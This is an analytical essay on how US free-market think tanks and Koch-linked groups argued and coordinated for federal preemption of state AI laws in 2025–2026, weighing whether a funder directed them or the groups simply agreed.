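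Thierer answered that AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution puts under the authority of Congress. A state that regulates how a company builds a model in effect regulates that model for everyone. In September 2025 he told another House hearing that the ideal of states as laboratories fails when "just one or two large states" impose their standard on the whole country (Thierer, *AI at a Crossroads*). He was referring to California and New York.

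His answer is strongest against bills like SB 1047, because a developer can't easily train a separate model for California. It is weaker against the Tennessee and Utah laws, which govern particular uses. An article on Lawfare makes roughly the same distinction and supports state experiments whose effects stay inside the state, such as a policy on AI in schools. The interstate argument also shows only that Congress may set the rules, not that it should suspend state rules before writing its own.

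Two common complaints about state laws are in some tension. If every company follows the strictest state, as Thierer told the September hearing, the country has one demanding rule rather than a patchwork of fifty. Jennifer Huddleston, a technology scholar at the Cato Institute, has argued that companies can't always do this with privacy laws, because the states use different models and each adds its own costs. Both complaints may be true of different laws, but they need different evidence.

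### What Mercatus and Cato scholars now argue

Scholars at Mercatus and Cato generally agree with Thierer that Congress, rather than the states, should set the main rules for AI. In comments to the Justice Department and the White House's National Economic Council, Cato's Huddleston (2025) supported the failed moratorium because it would have allowed a federal debate before a costly patchwork of state laws developed. She would let states decide how their own agencies and police use AI. Her comments cite three pieces co-written by Thierer, who works at R Street.

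Satya Marar of Mercatus took a similar view of the White House's 2026 legislative framework. He praised it for largely adopting "permissionless innovation" and for overriding state AI rules while leaving states to decide where data centres go (Marar, 2026, *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*). He mainly criticised it for lacking a federal privacy law to replace those of more than 20 states.

Both scholars draw much of their cost evidence from privacy law. Each cites a forecast that complying with California's privacy act would cost $55 billion. Marar reports that the number of affected businesses could be anywhere from 15,643 to 570,066, so the forecast is a rough guide even to privacy costs, and a weaker one to the costs of state AI laws.

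They disagree more about what the federal rules should contain. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at Mercatus, proposed that private bodies authorised and overseen by government should certify frontier developers. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models (Ball, 2025, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). In a later paper, he and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that frontier AI laws should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). Thierer would have regulators look at outcomes, so Ball accepted a kind of oversight that Thierer resisted. Marar's article doesn't address this question.

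Cato scholars moved closer to Ball's position in 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. The bill would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model. Licensed private auditors would check both documents twice a year. Cato's review was largely favourable because companies would have to "show their work" but could choose how to manage the risks.

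The reviewers worried that the industry might capture the licensing system for auditors. Thierer's 2024 moratorium would have allowed transparency measures but banned new licensing schemes, and might well have banned this one.

The draft would override state laws on developing AI but leave states to regulate its use. Cato's reviewers doubted that this division would work, since companies might still follow one state's rules on use nationwide. They also disliked the draft's three-year expiry date, because Congress could let the whole system lapse just as companies had adjusted to it. By contrast, Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft overrode so many state laws that it would do more harm than good as written, though he called it the best federal plan for frontier safety so far.

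Cato is interested in a federal law largely because it distrusts the executive branch. In June 2026 the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic found the order too complex to enforce and suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 was available again by mid-July, with tighter limits on what it would do.

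Cato's Juan Londoño argued that the White House's approach to frontier AI was licensing in disguise, and in some ways worse than FDA drug approval, which at least follows a known procedure (Londoño, 2026, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*). He asked Congress for a law with clear criteria that would apply "only to significant risks". Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, also preferred legislation to "impermanent White House executive orders". She wanted the law to presume that companies are free to use AI and to respond narrowly to specific problems, including cybersecurity.

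These positions make more allowance for catastrophic risk than Thierer's AI papers do, but they don't fully answer the objection that evidence can come too late. The draft that Cato's reviewers largely welcomed requires a developer to disclose and plan for a dangerous capability, but still lets the developer decide whether to release the model. Sexton would give that decision to the government.

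## How the groups coordinate their message on state AI laws

On January 28, 2026, AFP and 42 other organisations asked Congress to temporarily override some state AI laws, almost seven months after the Senate stripped the ten-year moratorium from the budget bill. The signatories of the letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), included trade associations, think tanks and campaign groups.

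The letter's signers wanted "targeted" preemption of state laws written specifically for AI while Congress prepared a permanent national framework. Existing laws would still apply, and federal agencies would keep their authority. The signers did not name a state law to override, a bill to support or a date when the preemption would end, so a group that wanted a two-year pause and a group that wanted ten years could both sign.

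The signatories' main objection was to the patchwork of state AI rules. States had introduced hundreds of AI bills, and the signatories feared that a few states would set rules for the whole country. They argued that compliance costs raise prices and reduce choices for consumers, and that startups suffer most because large firms can absorb those costs. They also warned that fragmented rules put the United States at a disadvantage against "global competitors". They did not name China, although a later letter did.

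The letter contains no evidence for the cost claims. Two months earlier, one signatory, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), had published a count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Only about one bill in nine became law, though 131 new laws in a year is still a lot to follow. CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

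The argument about startups is reasonable for broad laws such as Colorado's, but it doesn't work against laws that cover only the largest models. Illinois lawmakers passed one such law in May 2026 (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026).

### The 43 signatories

The table sorts the signatories by their known ties to the Koch network. For R Street and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, those ties are past grants.

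| Tie to the Koch network | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| AFP and its affiliates | 3 | AFP, the LIBRE Initiative, Concerned Veterans for America |
| Other groups with documented Koch funding | 2 | R Street Institute, Competitive Enterprise Institute |
| Industry associations | 4 | CCIA, Consumer Technology Association, NetChoice, Insights Association |
| No documented tie | 34 | Among them the Abundance Institute, Alliance for the Future, Americans for Tax Reform, the Consumer Choice Center and 11 state think tanks |

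The last row may well include other Koch grantees. Ruling that out would require searching years of tax returns from several Koch foundations.

Stand Together, the Mercatus Center and the Cato Institute did not sign the letter. It doesn't show which groups AFP invited, so their absence is not evidence that they objected, and Cato's Huddleston had supported the 2025 moratorium.

AFP "spearheaded" the letter, according to Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*. Alliance for the Future's own reasons for signing were close to the letter's. It argued that Congress had often stepped in when state rules threatened national markets, and that complicated rules favour large companies over new ones.

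Alliance for the Future had already called the Senate's removal of the moratorium "a serious loss" in *After Reconciliation*. Americans for Tax Reform and the Consumer Technology Association had also backed the moratorium in 2025. In these cases, AFP gathered existing supporters behind one text.

AFP was also listed first on a second letter, dated March 24, 2026, which Independent Women (2026) published. Its 32 signatories praised the White House's new legislative framework and urged Congress to adopt it. They wrote that the president had delivered the framework "today", but the White House had released it four days earlier, so someone probably drafted the letter for the launch. The signatories accepted a role for states in protecting children and consumers and preventing fraud.

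Of the 32 signatories in March, 28 had also signed in January. R Street and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the two outside groups with documented Koch funding, signed in January but not in March. Their absence is weak evidence of disagreement with their funder, because Concerned Veterans for America, which operates under AFP, also dropped out.

### Staff who moved between the groups

Several of the people involved have worked for more than one of these organisations. Neil Chilson, who signed both letters for the Abundance Institute, previously worked on reducing barriers to innovation at the Charles Koch Institute and Stand Together, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Neil Chilson*. *About Neil*, his biography on Congress's website, says he led this work at Stand Together. He then moved to the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, and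 from there to the Abundance Institute.

Before joining the Koch organisations, Chilson practised telecommunications law and served as acting chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, where he advised its acting chairman, Maureen Ohlhausen. The network may well have hired him for views he already held.

James Czerniawski co-signed AFP's comments on the AI Action Plan in March 2025. By January 2026 he was head of emerging technology policy at the Consumer Choice Center, and he signed the coalition letter for the Center. AFP signed it too. The Center already shared AFP's view before he joined. It had filed its own comments on the plan while he was still at AFP, and its *Comment on the Request for Information* lists permissionless innovation among the principles the Center wanted the government to follow.

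Thierer, formerly of Mercatus, signed for R Street in January. He and Chilson had already written a paper together in 2022 for a Federalist Society project, arguing against what they called the "coming onslaught" of rules on algorithmic fairness.

Dean Ball moved from Mercatus to the White House and then to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), which Stand Together Trust helps fund. FAI signed neither letter. Ball also accepted more oversight of developers than Thierer did, although both had worked at Mercatus.

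These job changes make coordination easy, since former colleagues know whom to call and already use the same arguments. A funder can also influence a field for years by giving people their early jobs in it, without telling them what to write. But the same career paths could also result from ordinary hiring in a small field, where employers look for people who agree with them.

### Shared phrases and different plans

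AFP and the Abundance Institute both filed comments on the AI Action Plan dated March 14, 2025, the day before the deadline. In the institute's *Comment on Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson and Smith (2025) began with much the same complaint as AFP. They counted more than 700 state AI bills by the end of February and, like AFP, expected the total to pass 1,000. Both groups cited Colorado's law as a warning, and Chilson and Smith described it as one "that no one knows how to implement".

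The January 2026 letter contains the same complaint about a "patchwork", but the word doesn't indicate Koch influence. The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and a startup group all used it in statements collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* during the 2025 moratorium fight. President Trump used it that November, according to Jung's article for the Washington Legal Foundation. Scott Peters, a Democratic congressman, also spoke of avoiding "a fifty-state patchwork" in a July 2026 announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte.

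The letter's warning that a few states could set "de facto national standards" is a closer match. Thierer, who signed the letter, had made that argument at a House hearing four months earlier. He may have suggested the line, or AFP may have taken it from his testimony, but the argument had become common by then.

The plans differed more than the complaints. While AFP proposed its "learning period", Chilson and Smith relied much more on the president. They wanted an executive order that would:

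- threaten states with the loss of federal money, including broadband grants, over their AI rules;
- give faster federal permits to projects in states with "AI-friendly" rules;
- exempt federal contractors from state AI laws that got in the way of their work.

They also wanted the attorney general to support a private lawsuit challenging a state AI law under the dormant commerce clause, the doctrine that states may not unduly burden interstate trade even where Congress has passed no law. They wanted Congress to limit developers' liability and establish a "right to compute", under which the government could restrict the private use of computing power only for a compelling reason.

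The January letter contains none of these measures. Its request for temporary preemption is much closer to AFP's learning period, as expected, since AFP organised the letter. Abundance and AFP proposed very different remedies on the same day in March 2025, which would be odd if they had agreed on a common message.

The Trump administration later adopted two measures of the kind that Chilson and Smith had proposed. An executive order of December 2025 tied some broadband money to states' AI laws and created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. The Justice Department then joined xAI's suit against Colorado. Officials didn't necessarily take either idea from Abundance, because grant conditions and lawsuits are standard tools for a president who dislikes state laws. The broadband measure had made little progress by June 2026, when the Commerce Department still hadn't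 published its list of "onerous" state laws.

### Responses to the federal proposals of 2026

The signatories agreed less once Congress had actual bills to consider. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would have overridden conflicting state laws, roughly what the January coalition had asked for. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which signed both letters, objected strongly. In *TPA Urges National AI Standard Without Red Tape*, it supported a national standard but rejected Blackburn's plans to end online platforms' legal immunity for users' posts and to impose a "duty of care" towards children.

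The Taxpayers Protection Alliance had praised the White House framework in the joint letter, but its *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* opposed the framework's grants and tax incentives to help small businesses adopt AI. Czerniawski, writing for the Consumer Choice Center, by contrast applauded the framework.

Free-market groups divided more seriously over the draft Great American AI Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte announced on June 4 in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft paired three years of preemption with regular audits of large developers. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, which had signed both letters, told the Washington Examiner that the "aggressive auditing regime" could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk. The Cato Institute worried about licensing the auditors but thought that using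 private ones might stop a government from inventing safety concerns to block a company it disliked.

Jung works at TechFreedom, another recipient of Koch network money. He described the three-year limit as a concession and thought a patchwork of state laws was becoming inevitable because Congress was gridlocked. It is unclear whether AFP supported the draft. Chilson testified at a House hearing later that month and has cited other draft bills on open-source AI and quantum computing (Chilson, 2026).

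In July Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, for developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office quoted FAI's AI policy director among the bill's supporters. King, another FAI researcher, called it the "most promising legislative proposal to date" on frontier AI risk. He liked the plan to license independent organisations to judge whether each developer's safety framework is adequate, because it avoids fixing technical standards in law.

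CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in favour. It had spent part of the spring opposing a broad AI bill in Connecticut, which it unsuccessfully asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto.

On November 19, 2026, Trahan announced a change that would undo much of what the January signatories wanted. The FRONTIER Act would now set minimum federal standards and leave more protective state laws in force. California could still adopt stricter rules than Congress, so the complaint about a few states setting national standards would remain. Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan had not released the full text by November 29.

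### Direction by a funder or agreement among allies

AFP clearly coordinated the January letter, but it is less clear whether the other groups signed because Koch's organisations fund them or because they agreed with the request.

Agreement among the groups explains more of the record than direction by the Koch network does. The case for direction rests on AFP's leading role, the former Koch employees at other groups and the grants to at least two signatories. But some signatories had backed preemption before AFP circulated a letter, and the trade associations' members have their own reasons to want fewer state laws. Opponents of preemption organise in the same way. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) records that more than 130 organisations, including the service workers' union SEIU, signed a letter against the Obernolte-Trahan draft on June 18,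 2026. Demand Progress convened that letter, but few people would conclude that it controls SEIU.

The groups' statements of independence are weak evidence that they act independently, because the wording is standard and a group that took instructions from a donor could use it too. Huddleston wrote that her 2025 comments did not represent any party or "special interest group". Chilson and Smith presented their filing as their own views, not necessarily those of the Abundance Institute. The Consumer Choice Center calls itself independent and non-partisan.

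Private records would be much better evidence. A grant agreement that required work on preemption, or an email in which a funder asked a grantee to sign, would suggest that funders direct the groups' position. So would a pattern of groups adopting the position soon after their first Koch grant. If similar groups without Koch money signed at about the same rate, that would suggest the groups agree on their own.

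The best public evidence of whether a funder directs its grantees would be how it reacts when one disagrees with it. FAI supports licensed auditors, which suggests that a group can take Koch money without sharing Thierer's opposition to new licensing schemes, although FAI has so many other donors that it could afford to lose the grant. The rewritten FRONTIER Act may provide a harder test. If AFP opposes the bill because it lets stricter state laws survive, but a group that depends heavily on Koch money supports it and still has its grant renewed, it would be hard to believe that the funder directs its grantees' positions.
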